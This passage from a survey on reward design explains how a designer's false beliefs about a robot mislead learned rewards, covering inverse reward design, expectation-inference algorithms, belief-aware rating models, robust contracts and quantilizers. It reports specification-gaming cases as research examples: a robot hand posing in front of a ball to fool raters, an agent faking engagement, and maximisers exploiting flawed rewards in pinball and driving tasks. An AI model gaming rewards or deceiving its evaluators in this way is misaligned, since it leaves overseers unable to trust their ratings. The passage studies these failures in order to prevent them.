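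In the worst class, the person couldn't show the best route, and each choice set contained routes missing from the other. The average regret was 2.06, compared with 0.23 and about 0 in the two most similar classes. The median was 0 in every class, so a few very bad cases account for the average. In those cases, the person's choice was the worst option the robot knew of, and the robot inferred the opposite of her actual preferences. For example, one simulated person picked the better of two bad routes, and the robot inferred that she liked lava and long routes.

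Freedman and colleagues suggest giving the robot a choice set that is too large rather than too small, since that makes the worst class less likely. They list proxy rewards among the kinds of feedback with a hidden choice set, but they tested only demonstrations, with choice sets drawn mostly at random. The garden robot also makes a slightly different error, which a larger choice set would not fix. It correctly includes both A and B in her choice set, but is wrong about what she thought each would do.

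False beliefs can cause similar problems for other ways of learning rewards. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (2024) considers people who compare short pieces of behaviour. If they judge each piece by how well they expect things to go afterwards, their answers depend on their beliefs about the environment as well as their goals. A robot that assumes those beliefs are correct can infer a reward that doesn't match the goals. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* models raters' beliefs explicitly. For each thing a rater might observe, it includes a probability distribution over what the rater thinks the AI did.

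### Does the switch theorem rule IRD out?

Mechergui and Sreedharan say it does, because the supervisor who has mixed up the two switches would not accept any reward that works in the true model.

However, IRD can solve the switch problem if it has the supervisor's model of the wiring. Suppose she values one end state 4 points more than the other, and the robot doesn't know which. She could have rewarded either switch, and she rewards the left one, which she believes leads to safety. With β = 1 and even priors, a robot that interprets her reward using her beliefs assigns a probability of 0.98 to her wanting the safe state. It then plans with the real wiring and presses the right-hand switch. A robot that interprets her reward using the real wiring assigns a probability of 0.98 to her wanting the unsafe state, the kind of reversal that Freedman and colleagues found.

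This works because the reward she writes and the reward the robot infers can take different forms. She rewards a switch press, and the robot infers a value for an end state. Mechergui and Sreedharan's framework has no rewards for end states, but IRD does. She might still object to the resulting behaviour if someone described it to her, but IRD doesn't require her approval.

The theorem does limit IRD when the available rewards can't express what the designer wants. In the earlier example of the greenhouse and the shed on a slippery slope, suppose the rewards depend only on the time spent in each building. Any such reward that explains her proxy will strand the real robot in the greenhouse, even if the robot knows what she believed. An expectation set avoids this problem because it can list both buildings.

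Saying that the theorem "rules out" IRD is too strong. The theorem does so only when the set of candidate rewards is too narrow, a limitation that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had already listed. The flowerbed calculation shows that IRD also fails with the wrong model of the designer. Mechergui and Sreedharan's experiments can't settle the question, because the version of IRD they tested skips the posterior. Their own algorithm also starts from the designer's model, so both groups agree that the robot needs to know it.

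The theorem by Marklund and colleagues about proxies with too little information is harder to avoid. A robot that plans with the average of its posterior is maximising a single reward function calculated from the designer's proxy. The calculation can't add information about her wishes that the inputs lack. If the robot knows nothing else about her or her surroundings, the average reward has the same bound as the proxy. The theorem doesn't cover a robot that stops and asks, because asking gives it new information.

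### Asking for more evidence

*Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) lets the robot choose what to ask. In its example, Alice designs an assistant that buys plane tickets. She wants a low price, but would pay $5 to avoid a stop and $3 to avoid an overnight flight. She adjusts the reward until the assistant picks the right ticket, a $7 non-stop flight, and never notices that she left out overnight flights. Ordinary IRD learns from her reward that the $7 flight was best, but not how she would rank the other tickets.

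The active version offers her a choice between two reward functions that both ignore stops. With one, the robot would buy a $6 overnight ticket, and with the other, an $8 daytime ticket. She wants neither ticket, but her choice of the $8 one shows that she would pay more to avoid flying overnight. The robot asks the question it expects to be most informative about the intended reward, then updates its posterior with the IRD formula.

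Mindermann and colleagues tested this on choices among 100 flights and on a navigation task with 20 hot and cold objects. When they compared question sizes, questions that offered a small set of rewards, even when chosen at random, led to better decisions in new environments than full IRD after as few as five questions. Choosing the questions actively improved the results further. The robot could also learn a complicated reward, with hundreds of interactions between features, from questions about simple ones. A simulated designer answered the questions using the same formula that the robot used to interpret the answers, which favors the method. Mindermann and colleagues also point out that their method can't learn the weight of a feature that is absent from the training environment, such as the lava in Alice's case.

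Another way to get more evidence is to ask the designer for several reward functions. When a designer tunes one reward for many environments, a change that improves the robot's behavior in one often worsens it in another. Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018), in *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, let people write a separate reward for each environment. The robot treats each one as evidence about a common intended reward and combines them by multiplying their likelihoods.

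They tried this with 30 people on grid maps and 60 people on a simulated robot arm that had to move around a table, a vase and a person. Writing a separate reward for each environment took 51.4% less time than writing one reward for all of them, and led to 69.8% less regret in new environments. People also rated it much easier. In the grid study, applying IRD to the single reward also reduced its regret, though the separate rewards still did better. This is some evidence that IRD works on rewards written by real people.

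Further studies on grid maps found smaller reductions, of 25.7% in time and 43.6% in regret. The method helped most when each map contained three or four of the five terrains. The trade-offs between two terrains were easy anyway, and a map with all five was as hard as the whole problem. The saving in time was clear with five maps but not with three, seven or nine.

The participants had little chance to hold false beliefs about the robot, because they could see the route that each reward produced and Ratner and colleagues had shown them the route to aim for. If they had held such beliefs, writing separate rewards could have made the resulting error worse. Suppose the garden designer writes proxy A for each of five gardens, with the same false belief about the border, and the robot assumes that she knew it could climb. Multiplying the evidence lowers the probability that she minds about the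 flowers from 0.02 to roughly one in 100 million. The formula treats her five omissions as independent signs that she doesn't care, although they all come from the same mistake.

*Assisted Robust Reward Design* combines the two ideas. The robot proposes the environment from which it expects to learn most, and the designer writes a reward that works there. The paper reports simulations and a study in which 14 robotics experts designed rewards for a simulated car over four rounds. Their rewards led to fewer violations, such as collisions or leaving the road, when the method picked the environments than when the experimenters picked them at random or by difficulty. In some of the most revealing environments, the car narrowly missed another vehicle, which broke none of the seven scoring rules. The method assumes the model of how the car moves is correct.

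*A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (Shi and Knox, 2026) describes a related method that doesn't use probabilities. It helps non-experts turn a task description into a list of measurable outcomes. It then tracks every set of weights consistent with the person's stated preferences, and the person answers further questions until the remaining sets are close enough together. But these questions only cover the weights of outcomes already on the list.

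The value of any such question depends on what the garden designer believes the robot can do when she answers. If the robot asks her to choose between proxies A and B and she has to imagine the results, she pictures it taking the path both times and has no reason to prefer either. Her answer will be informative if the robot shows her what it would really do, because she then sees it climb the border. From then on, the robot should interpret her new answer as coming from someone who knows it can climb, and her original reward as coming from someone who didn't.

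## Working out what the designer believed

Inverse reward design works better when the robot knows what the designer believed, but someone has to supply that information. Mechergui and Sreedharan propose an algorithm that also needs this information, but uses it to work out where the designer must have expected the robot to go rather than to estimate how much she values each outcome. The robot then checks whether it can still go there and asks her about anything that prevents it.

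### From the reward back to the expectations

The robot starts with the designer's reward, her model and the true model. It assumes that she expected it to follow an optimal policy in her own model. It also assumes that she has only two kinds of expectation: the robot should reach certain states, and it should never enter certain others. The algorithm has five steps:

1. List every state that no optimal policy visits in her model. Any state she wants the robot to avoid must be on this avoid list, because otherwise she would have rejected the reward.
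2. List every state that all optimal policies visit in her model. Any state she wants the robot to reach must be on this visit list, for the same reason.
3. Look for a policy in the true model that reaches everything on the visit list and nothing on the avoid list. If there is one, follow it.
4. If there isn't, find the policy that conflicts least with the lists, and ask her whether the robot really needs to visit or avoid the states where it conflicts.
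5. Turn each yes into a fixed requirement, cross a state off its list after each no, and return to step 3.

The robot stops when it finds a policy, when her fixed requirements prove impossible, or when it has nothing left to ask.

In the garden, the only optimal policy in the designer's model is to take the path. The visit list therefore contains the shed and every square of the path, and the avoid list contains everything else, including the flowerbed. The real robot can also take the path, so it does so without asking anything.

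Suppose a branch blocks the path and the shortest way round it crosses the flowerbed. The robot would ask whether it has to reach the shed (yes), use the blocked part of the path (no), keep out of the flowerbed (yes) and keep off the lawn (no). It could then cross the lawn instead. The designer would never have thought to mention the flowerbed, but she can easily answer a question about it. The robot finds that question itself by comparing her model with the true one.

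Mechergui and Sreedharan's method identifies goals and dangers from the behaviour the reward produces in the designer's model. This avoids two errors that a simpler method could make by treating states with high rewards as goals and states with low rewards as dangers. The simpler method would miss the flowerbed, which has no special reward, and it might mistake a bonus for passing a path marker for a goal. However, under Mechergui and Sreedharan's method, the robot sticks to the trip the designer pictured whenever it can, even if she would prefer a short cut.

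### A constraint that needs correcting

The robot does this with *linear programs*, which maximise a weighted sum subject to limits on other weighted sums. The unknowns are the occupancies. To test whether a state belongs on the avoid list, the robot fixes the total reward at its highest possible value in her model and maximises the state's occupancy. If the maximum is zero, no optimal policy visits the state. To test for the visit list, the robot sets the state's occupancy to zero and checks whether any optimal policy remains.

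In step 4, each listed state gets a variable d that measures how far the policy departs from the list, and the program minimises the sum of all the d's. For a state to avoid, d equals the occupancy. For a state to visit, the preprint gives the constraint as

occupancy + d ≥ 0.

That constraint has no effect, because an occupancy is never negative. The inequality holds with d = 0 even if the robot never reaches the state, so the robot would never ask about a goal it was going to miss. The constraint for goals that she has already confirmed has the same fault. Both constraints need a small positive threshold on the right-hand side instead of zero.

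The threshold must be small enough that a late visit still counts. On the scale used earlier, with γ at 0.9, a single visit after 50 steps has an occupancy of about 0.0005, so a threshold of 0.001 would count that state as missed. A tiny threshold also makes missing a goal seem minor compared with entering a state on the avoid list. The robot would then begin by asking whether it needs to reach the shed at all, which wastes a question but does no harm.

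### Results on five kinds of grid

Mechergui and Sreedharan tested the algorithm on five kinds of simulated grid, each in four sizes, with five random layouts planned for each size. The robot had to reach a goal and avoid some randomly chosen squares. The table gives averages, and the last column is for their simplified version of inverse reward design.

| Grid | What the simulated person has wrong | Questions on the smallest and largest grids | Time on the largest grid | Expectations broken by simplified IRD on the largest grid |
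|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walkway | Unaware of a movable walkway the robot can use | 2.2 (4×4), 14.25 (11×11) | 139 seconds | 3.6 |
| Obstacles | Where the obstacles are | 2.4 (4×4), 11.75 (11×11) | 135 seconds | 6.0 |
| Four rooms | Which doors the robot can use | 1.4 (5×5), 4.44 (12×12) | 225 seconds | 1.0 |
| Puddle | Where each type of terrain lies | 3.0 (5×5), 2.44 (11×11) | 133 seconds | 1.3 |
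| Maze | Which passages are open | 1.66 (3×3), 7.5 (9×9) | 35 seconds | 1.4 |

The robot asked about only a small share of the squares, averaging 14.25 questions even on the largest walkway grid, or about 12% of its 121 squares. (Five whole numbers can't average 14.25, so the number of runs behind each figure must have varied.) An earlier method that asks about possible side effects solved none of the problems within 30 minutes, but the researchers had made its task as hard as possible by treating every feature as unknown.

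The comparison with inverse reward design is weak because it used a simplified version of the method. That version gave a high reward to everything on the visit list and a negative reward to everything on the avoid list, then planned with those rewards. It had no posterior, did not plan cautiously and could not ask questions. Its failures to meet expectations are better evidence for the value of asking than against the original method.

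The algorithm violated none of the person's expectations, but that follows from how the researchers set up the test. They gave the robot the person's exact model and had a program that knew the right answers reply to every question. They also assumed that the person expected only optimal behaviour. In an appendix, they consider someone who might expect any reasonably good policy. The avoid list would then include every state that at least one such policy avoids, and the visit list every state that at least one visits. Many states would be on both lists, so the robot would probably have to ask many more questions.

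### A set of possible beliefs

The method of Tulli and colleagues requires only a set of models that includes the person's own. For each model, the agent finds the bottleneck states, which a person with that model would regard as unavoidable. It pools these states and, if it can pass through all of them on its way to the goal, does so without asking. Otherwise, it asks which of them the person wants it to visit.

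The order of the questions affects how many the guide needs to ask. Suppose the tourist might want to see a bridge, the city centre and an old gate, and the guide can fit in the centre with either the bridge or the gate, but not both. Asking about the centre first doesn't help, because neither answer settles which places to visit. If the guide asks about the bridge and the tourist says no, it can stop asking and visit the other two. If the tourist says yes, the guide only needs to ask about the gate. The guide treats yes and no as equally likely, so it expects to ask 1.5 questions instead of three.

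Tulli and colleagues model this choice as a separate Markov decision process, in which the actions are questions and each question carries a penalty. They prove that the agent loses nothing by asking first about any places it cannot reach, because it can't be sure of a satisfactory plan until it knows whether those places matter.

With 20 possible models on 4×4 grids, the method needed an average of 2.0 to 3.3 questions, depending on the type of grid, while asking about every bottleneck took 3.7 to 4.8. On 8×8 grids the averages were 3.2 and 11.6, except in a four-room layout, where both were 3.2. The reduction on 6×6 grids was smaller and could be due to chance. Each setting had only three trials, and a program again answered the questions.

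In principle, the set of models could include every way the world might work. Bottlenecks depend only on which moves are possible, so even an infinite set of models reduces to a finite one. But almost any square is a bottleneck in some imaginable world, so the agent would have to treat nearly every square as one the person might want to visit. It would then need to ask more questions than an agent that knew more about the person's beliefs.

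This method also wouldn't save the flowers, because it looks for places the person wrongly thinks the agent is bound to visit, whereas the garden designer wrongly thinks the robot can't enter the flowerbed. For places the agent should visit, its standard is stricter than Mechergui and Sreedharan's. It requires every successful trip to pass through each of those places, while their standard of an occupancy above zero only requires the robot to get there some of the time.

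### Reading beliefs from behaviour

Mechergui and Sreedharan suggest that a robot could learn the designer's model before using it. They point to *Where Do You Think You're Going?* (2018), in which Reddy, Dragan and Levine infer people's beliefs about what actions do from their behavior.

Suppose the designer steers the garden robot with a joystick and has been asked to reach the shed as fast as possible. If the bed is bare soil and she still goes round it, she probably thinks the robot can't climb the border. If the bed is full of tulips, she might go round it for that reason or because she likes tulips. One detour can't reveal both her beliefs and her goals, but the robot can learn her beliefs from tasks where it knows her goal, and then use those beliefs to learn her goals in other tasks.

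A false belief can make someone's behaviour more informative if the robot knows about the belief. In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) simulated people with various biases, including false beliefs about what their actions lead to. In one version, the person replaces each outcome's probability p with pⁿ and rescales the results to add up to 1. When n is 0.1, someone facing a 90% chance of one outcome and a 10% chance of another acts as if the chances were about 55% and 45%.

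The robot watched each simulated person act in small random environments and, given the exact form of the person's bias, estimated which of 64 rewards the person had. When the robot had 30 steps of behaviour to learn from, seven of the eight types of bias could make its estimate better than watching a perfectly rational person would. Optimism, an exaggerated belief that good outcomes will happen, helped most, followed by the n = 0.1 belief.

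A driving example suggests why. A far-sighted driver may merge and stay in lane whether or not she likes speed, because that is the best plan either way. A short-sighted driver starts to overtake if she likes speed and stays in lane if she doesn't, so her behaviour reveals her preference. But a false belief can also hide a preference, as the garden designer's belief about the border hid how she felt about flowers.

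### When the evaluator misjudges what happened

False beliefs also affect rewards that an agent learns from people's ratings. In a case from 2017, evaluators watched videos of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. Sometimes the hand was only between the camera and the ball but seemed to be holding it, so the evaluators rated it well and the agent received a reward without grasping the ball.

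A false belief about what the agent can do may also cause this kind of error. If the garden designer believes the robot can't climb, she may blame a fox when she finds the tools in the shed and the tulips flattened, and so give the trip full marks.

In *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, Leon Lang and Patrick Forré propose interpreting an evaluator's ratings according to what she believed she saw. They describe behaviour as a list of features, each with a strength. Her rating is the sum of the strengths she believed the features had, each multiplied by how much she values that feature. The true worth of the behaviour uses the same values with the actual strengths. Given her beliefs, a learner can work out her values from the ratings and then apply them to the actual behaviour.

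Suppose the designer watches two videos of the hand moving smoothly. In the first, it seems to grasp the ball, and she gives it 5 points. In the second, it plainly doesn't, and she gives it 1. In the first video, the hand was actually just in front of the ball. A learner that attributes the 5 points to what happened will reward posing in front of balls. A learner that attributes them to what she believed will infer that smooth movement is worth 1 point and a grasp is worth 4, so it will value a smooth movement that ends in the pose at 1 point and one that ends in a real grasp at 5.

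Lang and Forré show that this method determines her values completely if every combination of features that can occur is a weighted sum of combinations she believed she saw in some example. With two features, two sufficiently different examples are enough. She can misjudge some examples, but she has to notice each kind of problem at least sometimes.

Their example is an evaluator who rates computer code for validity, simplicity, syntax errors and security holes. She sees four pieces of code and misses a security hole in one of them. Her ratings then fit a reward that favours security holes just as well as one that penalises them. If she also rates a fifth piece and spots its security hole, the ambiguity disappears, even though she still misses the first one.

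The calculation assumes that the learner knows the evaluator's list of features and exactly what she believed each time, which nobody would know in practice. Lang and Forré therefore ask when a different belief model would work instead. One model *covers* another if it can represent every combination of values and ratings that the other can. Suppose the evaluator cares only about whether the hand grasps the ball, while the learner's model has separate features for grasps from the left and from the right. The learner's model covers hers because it can give both features the same value.

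A covering model can always represent the truth, but it can leave other possibilities open too. If it leaves no others, the learner gets the right answer without knowing the evaluator's real model. In another of their examples, a hand has to press a button on a 2×2 grid. The evaluator sees the grid from below, so she can't tell the upper row from the lower one. If the learner's model gives each arrangement its own value, the learner can't tell a reward for pressing in one arrangement from an equal reward for pressing in its mirror image, because both would produce the same ratings. If the learner also assumes that mirror images are equally good, her ratings determine the rest.

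For real systems, Lang and Forré suggest using a large AI model's internal activations as features. The learner would fit a reward to the model's activations when it represents the evaluator's view, then apply that reward to the activations for what really happened. To get the evaluator's view, the learner could show the model only what she saw, instruct it to think like a typical evaluator, or use an earlier, less capable version of it. They call this part the most speculative. Instructing a model to think like a person may change what it writes without changing its activations. The paper includes no experiments.

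### Correcting the person's picture of the robot

A robot can try to correct a false belief instead of working around it. In *model reconciliation*, a term from research on AI planning, the robot compares its own model with its estimate of the person's model and explains the differences. Many versions assume the robot already knows the person's model, and have it explain only why its plan is the best one.

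*Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* (Besch, Mai and colleagues, 2026) gives a more practical example, a wheelchair with a robot arm. The user asks why the arm can't do something, such as grasp a greenish cup, and the question is the robot's evidence of what the user believes. A language model picks out the object and the action from the question, then searches the robot's records for the source of the disagreement. The robot may never have learned about that kind of object, may not have detected this one, may have no skill for the action, or may be waiting for a condition such as an open door.

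The robot may be the one that is wrong, and the user can correct its mistakes about the current scene. For example, if the robot explains that it can't open a drawer because the drawer is already open, the user can reply that the drawer is closed, and the robot corrects its model. If the robot lacks a skill, it can say so, but an expert has to add the skill.

Besch and colleagues tried the system on the real arm and then tested it on 40 simulated exchanges, running each three times. It correctly explained every failure to find an object and 79% of the cases with an unmet condition. Some errors came from odd names in the robot's database, such as a kitchen cabinet listed under its IKEA product name. Adding a short dictionary of such names raised the 79% to 92%. One of the researchers and the same language model that ran the system graded the answers. Their grades agreed closely, but the model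 was not an independent judge because it was grading its own work.

All of these conversations start when the robot fails to do something the user expected, so they suit users who overestimate it. The garden designer underestimates her robot. She thinks she already knows why it can't cross the border, so she has no reason to ask. To correct her, the robot would have to raise the subject itself before it first crosses the flowers.

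### When the inferred beliefs are wrong

Suppose the garden robot runs Mechergui and Sreedharan's algorithm but wrongly assumes that the designer knows it can climb. In the model it attributes to her, the straight route is the only optimal policy, so the robot puts the flowerbed on the visit list instead of the avoid list. The straight route satisfies both lists, so the robot drives over the flowers without asking her, having concluded that she might want it to. The algorithm guarantees that the policy will meet her expectations only if the robot is right about her beliefs.

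Chan and colleagues found that when a robot inferred a person's reward by treating systematic biases as random mistakes, its estimate could end up less accurate than the one it started with. The robot did better when it assumed the right type of bias, even if it got the strength wrong. This is a reason for the garden robot to allow for the designer having underestimated how well it can climb, even if nobody knows by how much.

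In one experiment by Freedman and colleagues, a single unnoticed assumption misled the robot. The simulated person demonstrated a route across a grid with lava. The best demonstration avoided the lava and never reached the goal square, but the person considered only routes that ended there, as someone might on hearing the word "goal". Her best remaining option was long and went through lava. The robot assumed that she had considered the lava-free route and rejected it, so it badly misjudged what she wanted. This mistake reduced the reward by 0.67 points, a third of the value of reaching the goal.

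Freedman and colleagues also prove that such errors can cancel out on average. This happens if the person would make the same choice from her real options as from the ones the robot assumes, and if the robot is as likely to be wrong in one direction as in the other. A robot that always assumes people know everything it can do errs in only one direction, so its errors may not cancel.

When a person does something that is impossible under the robot's model of her, Freedman and colleagues recommend that the robot fall back on a safe policy, because it has clear evidence that its model is wrong. The garden designer's reward gives the robot no such evidence, because someone who didn't care about flowers and knew the robot could climb would have written the same reward.

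### From small grids to people

The algorithm took nearly four minutes on the largest grid in Mechergui and Sreedharan's experiments, which had 144 squares. It has to solve separate linear programs for every state before its first question, and a robot with cameras and joints can be in far more states than anyone could list. On Tulli and colleagues' 8×8 grids, just working out which bottlenecks the agent could visit together took more than five minutes.

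*Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) describes a method closer to practice. It deals with what people neglect to demonstrate, not with what they believe about the robot. Someone teaching an arm to carry a coffee cup may concentrate on keeping the cup upright and move it past a laptop at varying distances. The robot assumes that the person was controlling whatever stays nearly constant across the demonstrations. If something varies widely and seems relevant to the task, the robot says that it is unsure about it and asks for more demonstrations.

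Merker and colleagues tried this with 12 people and a real robot arm. Before giving extra demonstrations, participants heard which feature the robot was unsure about, watched it perform the task, or received no guidance. On a scale where the full range of possible rewards is 1, the learned reward improved by 0.021 when the robot named the feature. It got worse by 0.016 when participants watched the robot and by 0.018 when they had no guidance. The small gain depends partly on the learning method, which gave the named feature extra weight. The researchers also chose which feature the robot named, so it was always the right one.

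Watching the robot arm did not help these participants, although a film of the garden robot climbing the border would correct its designer's mistake at once. The participants already knew all four goals of the task and had to notice which one the arm was neglecting, which is harder than noticing that a robot has entered a flowerbed.

The same method would treat the garden designer's false belief as a preference. Because she thinks the robot can't enter the flowerbed, all her demonstrations would spend zero time there. The robot would take that consistency as a sign that she was carefully avoiding the flowers. It would be right to keep out of them, but it would draw the same conclusion about a bed of bare soil that she thought it couldn't enter.

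## Rewards and limits that work without accurate beliefs

A robot that misjudges its designer's beliefs can drive over her flowers without asking. Instead of relying on the robot to judge her beliefs correctly, she can look for a reward, or a limit on the robot, that gives tolerable results whatever the robot turns out to be able to do. Worst-case planning and hardened environments partly achieve this. Economists have studied a similar problem, in which an employer has to set a worker's pay without knowing everything the worker could do to earn it.

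### Paying a worker whose options are unknown

*Robustness and Linear Contracts* (Carroll, 2015) describes an employer who can see what a worker produces but not what he does. Each action the worker can take has a nonnegative cost to him and leads to some output, which may be random. The employer knows some of these actions, including at least one that produces more than it costs. The worker may have others, and the employer has no idea how likely they are. She can make his pay depend on output in any way, but she can't pay him less than zero. Both care only about average earnings, and he picks the action with the highest average pay after costs.

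She judges a pay scheme by its *guarantee*, the lowest average profit it could bring her, whatever actions he has besides the ones she knows. Carroll proves that no scheme has a better guarantee than the best *linear* one, which pays the worker a fixed share of output. The proof covers every scheme she fixes in advance, but not schemes she draws at random.

Suppose the only productive action she knows yields 100 every time and costs the worker 36. If his share is α, this action earns him 100α − 36, so he will switch to an unknown action only if it earns him at least as much. His pay is α times output, so the average output of the new action has to be at least 100 − 36/α. She keeps a share of 1 − α, which gives her a guarantee of

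(1 − α)(100 − 36/α).

| Pay scheme | Her profit if he has only the known action | Her guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| 40% of output | 60 | 6 |
| 50% of output | 50 | 14 |
| 60% of output | 40 | 16 |
| 70% of output | 30 | 14.6 |
| 80% of output | 20 | 11 |
| Bonus of 42.4 once output reaches 50 | 57.6 | 1.15 |

The guarantee peaks at 16, when α = 0.6. If she were sure the worker had no other actions, she could offer him 36%, just enough to cover his cost, and keep 64. If her beliefs are right, the guarantee therefore costs her 24, because she keeps 40 instead of 64.

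An employer who trusts her beliefs about what the worker can do would prefer the bonus in the last row to the 60% share. The bonus leaves him 6.4 after costs if he uses the known action. But he may also have a free action that produces exactly 50 about 15% of the time and nothing otherwise, which would also earn him 6.4 on average. If it succeeded slightly more often, he would switch to it, and she would make 7.6 about 15% of the time, an average of 1.15. No other bonus for reaching 50 guarantees her more.

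A share of output protects her because the worker will switch to an unknown action only if it pays him well, which requires it to produce a lot. Under the 60% share, the known action earns him 24, so any replacement has to produce at least 40 on average. The bonus doesn't tie his pay to output in this way, because his pay jumps when output reaches 50 and stays flat on either side.

A bonus of 60 for producing 100 would also guarantee her 16, but only because the action she knows about always produces 100. Carroll shows that if every productive action she knows about could lead to any level of output, only linear schemes give the best guarantee.

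One objection is that the worst case always involves a worker who produces output without effort. Carroll answers that a linear scheme is still best when the employer knows the minimum effort required for each average level of output. The result also holds if the employer allows for only one action beyond those she knows, so it doesn't depend on imagining a worker with extraordinary powers.

Linear pay can be expensive for an employer who knows more than Carroll assumes. *Simple versus Optimal Contracts* (Dütting, Roughgarden and Talgam-Cohen, 2018) gives an example in which a worker can produce 1 at no cost or 3 at a cost of 4/3. An employer who knows this can pay 4/3 for an output of 3 and nothing otherwise, which earns her 5/3. Paying the worker a fixed share of output earns her at most 1. With n possible actions, the best linear scheme can earn as little as 1/n of what the best scheme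 overall would.

### Random shares and repeated hiring

The employer can raise her guarantee by drawing the worker's share at random. Peng and Tang (2024), in *Optimal Robust Contract Design*, derive the best way to do this. In the worked example, drawing a share between 0 and about 72% according to their formula raises her guarantee from 16 to about 28.3. Randomizing helps because the worst case depends on the share. For a fixed share of 60%, it is a free action that produces just over 40, but no set of actions is that bad for every share she might draw.

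The higher figure is an average over draws. In about 35% of them, the share is below 36%, which is too low to cover the cost of the known action. The gain disappears if an adversary can choose the worker's actions after seeing the draw. *Randomization and the Robustness of Linear Contracts* reports that the gain can be arbitrarily large and that the employer doesn't need to commit to the draw in advance.

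An employer can also learn from experience. In *Robust Contracts with Exploration* (Liu, 2022), she hires a series of workers and sees which action each of them chose. Suppose the first worker, who receives a 60% share of the output, chooses an action that yields 81 on average and costs him 16. If later workers can do everything earlier ones could, Carroll's formula now gives a best share of 44% for the last worker, which guarantees the employer an average profit of at least 25.

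Liu finds that linear pay remains optimal while an employer is learning, but the right share for the first worker depends on how she thinks workers' abilities are related. The following comparisons assume two workers and one known action. If new actions may appear between hires, she should start with a higher share than Carroll's, because generous pay makes a valuable action more likely to be revealed. If all workers have exactly the same actions, she should start with a lower share, because the first worker's choice also rules out every action he would have preferred, which gives her more information for setting the second worker's pay. If the workers' abilities are unrelated, she learns nothing about the second worker from the first and should use Carroll's share for both.

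An AI agent in training is like a workforce that keeps gaining new actions. But the employer in this model sees each action's cost and full range of results, which Liu calls a strong assumption.

### What carries over to AI

An AI agent's reward is usually just a number, so the designer loses nothing by giving the agent all of it. She can set the agent's share at 100%, which makes its reward equal to the output she wants, and she doesn't need the compromise that produced the 60% share. That compromise matters again when the reward is money. *An Introduction to Contract Theory for Computer Scientists* (Dütting, Feldman and Talgam-Cohen, 2026) gives an example in which a brand pays an AI marketing agent according to profit or audience engagement.

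The theorem also assumes that the employer can measure output itself, rather than a proxy for it. Suppose she pays 60% of what a meter shows, and the worker can make the meter show 100 at no cost while producing nothing. He earns 60 instead of 24, and she loses 60. Carroll similarly warns that the model does not suit situations in which the worker could steal the output. The marketing example has the same weakness if the brand pays for engagement, because an agent could raise engagement with fake accounts. The brand could instead pay a share of the profit that reaches its bank account, which would be harder to fake.

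The garden designer's reward of −1 per step measures only speed, not flowers, so making it more or less linear would not help.

When a designer has a trustworthy measure, Carroll's result is a reason to make the reward proportional to that measure instead of giving a bonus for reaching a threshold. Pass/fail graders resemble the bonus because they give full marks for barely passing.

### Choosing at random from the best ordinary behaviour

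A designer who can't measure everything she cares about can limit how far the agent departs from behaviour she has reason to trust. *New paper* (2015), an announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, presents Jessica Taylor's proposal for doing this, the *quantilizer*. Taylor's example of the danger is an agent that tries to make as much money as possible on the stock market, even if that causes a crash.

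*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) defines a quantilizer as an agent that starts with a *base distribution* of actions, such as those in human demonstrations. It ranks the actions by proxy reward, keeps the top share q, and picks one at random in proportion to how often people took it. With q = 0.1 it picks from the top tenth. With q = 1 it imitates people, and as q approaches 0 it becomes an ordinary maximiser limited to actions people have taken.

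A quantilizer takes no action more than 1/q times as often as the base distribution does. If the average harm missing from the proxy is k under the base distribution, it is at most k/q under the quantilizer. This limit holds even if the designer doesn't know what the harm is or that the agent can cause it. Suppose one action does 1,000 units of harm and people take it once in 1,000 times. Its average harm is 1 unit under the base distribution, so with q = 0.1 it is at most 10 under the quantilizer. If that action had the highest score, a maximiser would take it every time and do an average of 1,000 units of harm.

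The untrained garden robot, which mostly wanders and crosses the border once in 10,000 trips, can serve as the base distribution.

| q | Chance of crossing the flowers | Average value to the designer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | −33.2 |
| 0.3 | 0.03% | −17.3 |
| 0.1 | 0.1% | −12.0 |
| 0.01 | 1% | −12.5 |
| 0.001 | 10% | −16.5 |
| 0.0001 | 100% | −57.0 |

The designer still has to choose q, but she has a wide margin for error here. Between 0.1 and 0.01 the result hardly changes.

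The bound depends on how often the base behaviour does harm. *When to use quantilization* defends this reliance by arguing that a teacher may forget to include some failures in the reward, but ought not to forget the ones she often commits herself. A false belief about what the robot can do may even help. A designer who thinks the robot can't climb will never steer it over the border, so a quantilizer built on her demonstrations will never cross it either. A false belief about the effects of the robot's actions is more dangerous. If she wrongly thinks the wheels don't hurt wet grass and crosses the lawn in half of her demonstrations, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 could cross it on every trip.

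Carey also shows that the guarantee holds only if there is a limit on how much the proxy can undervalue an action. Without that limit, the demonstrations might contain terrible harms offset by equally large hidden benefits, and a quantilizer might keep the harms and drop the benefits. Only pure imitation has a guarantee in that case. If the limit is instead on how bad the hidden harms can be, either imitation or plain maximising has the best guarantee. So a designer needs some idea of what kind of mistake her reward contains.

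The drawback is that the agent can only do what people already do, and only as well as their better attempts. If every demonstration is poor, the top tenth will be poor too.

Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks with deliberately flawed rewards. In one, a car had to reach a finish line but was rewarded for being far to the right, so a maximiser parked on the right-hand hill. In another, a one-legged robot had to hop forward but was rewarded for leaning forward, so a maximiser fell over. The third was a pinball game in which a maximiser trapped the ball between two bumpers to score indefinitely. The quantilizers got higher true scores than the maximisers in all three tasks.

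The quantilizers' results against plain imitation were less encouraging. The strictest quantilizer, with q = 0.01, clearly beat imitation at hopping, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation on the other two tasks, including pinball, the only task where the theoretical guarantee applied. A lack of data may explain part of the shortfall, since a q of 0.01 leaves only about four of the 380 recorded pinball games to learn from.

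In a long task, choosing each move separately from the top tenth weakens the limit, because the increases in probability multiply. A particular sequence of three moves could become 1,000 times as likely as in the base distribution. The robot in the garden table avoids this by choosing among whole trips. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends this kind of limit to tasks with many steps and shows that computing the policy is not fundamentally harder than ordinary optimisation.

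### Penalties for departing from a reference policy

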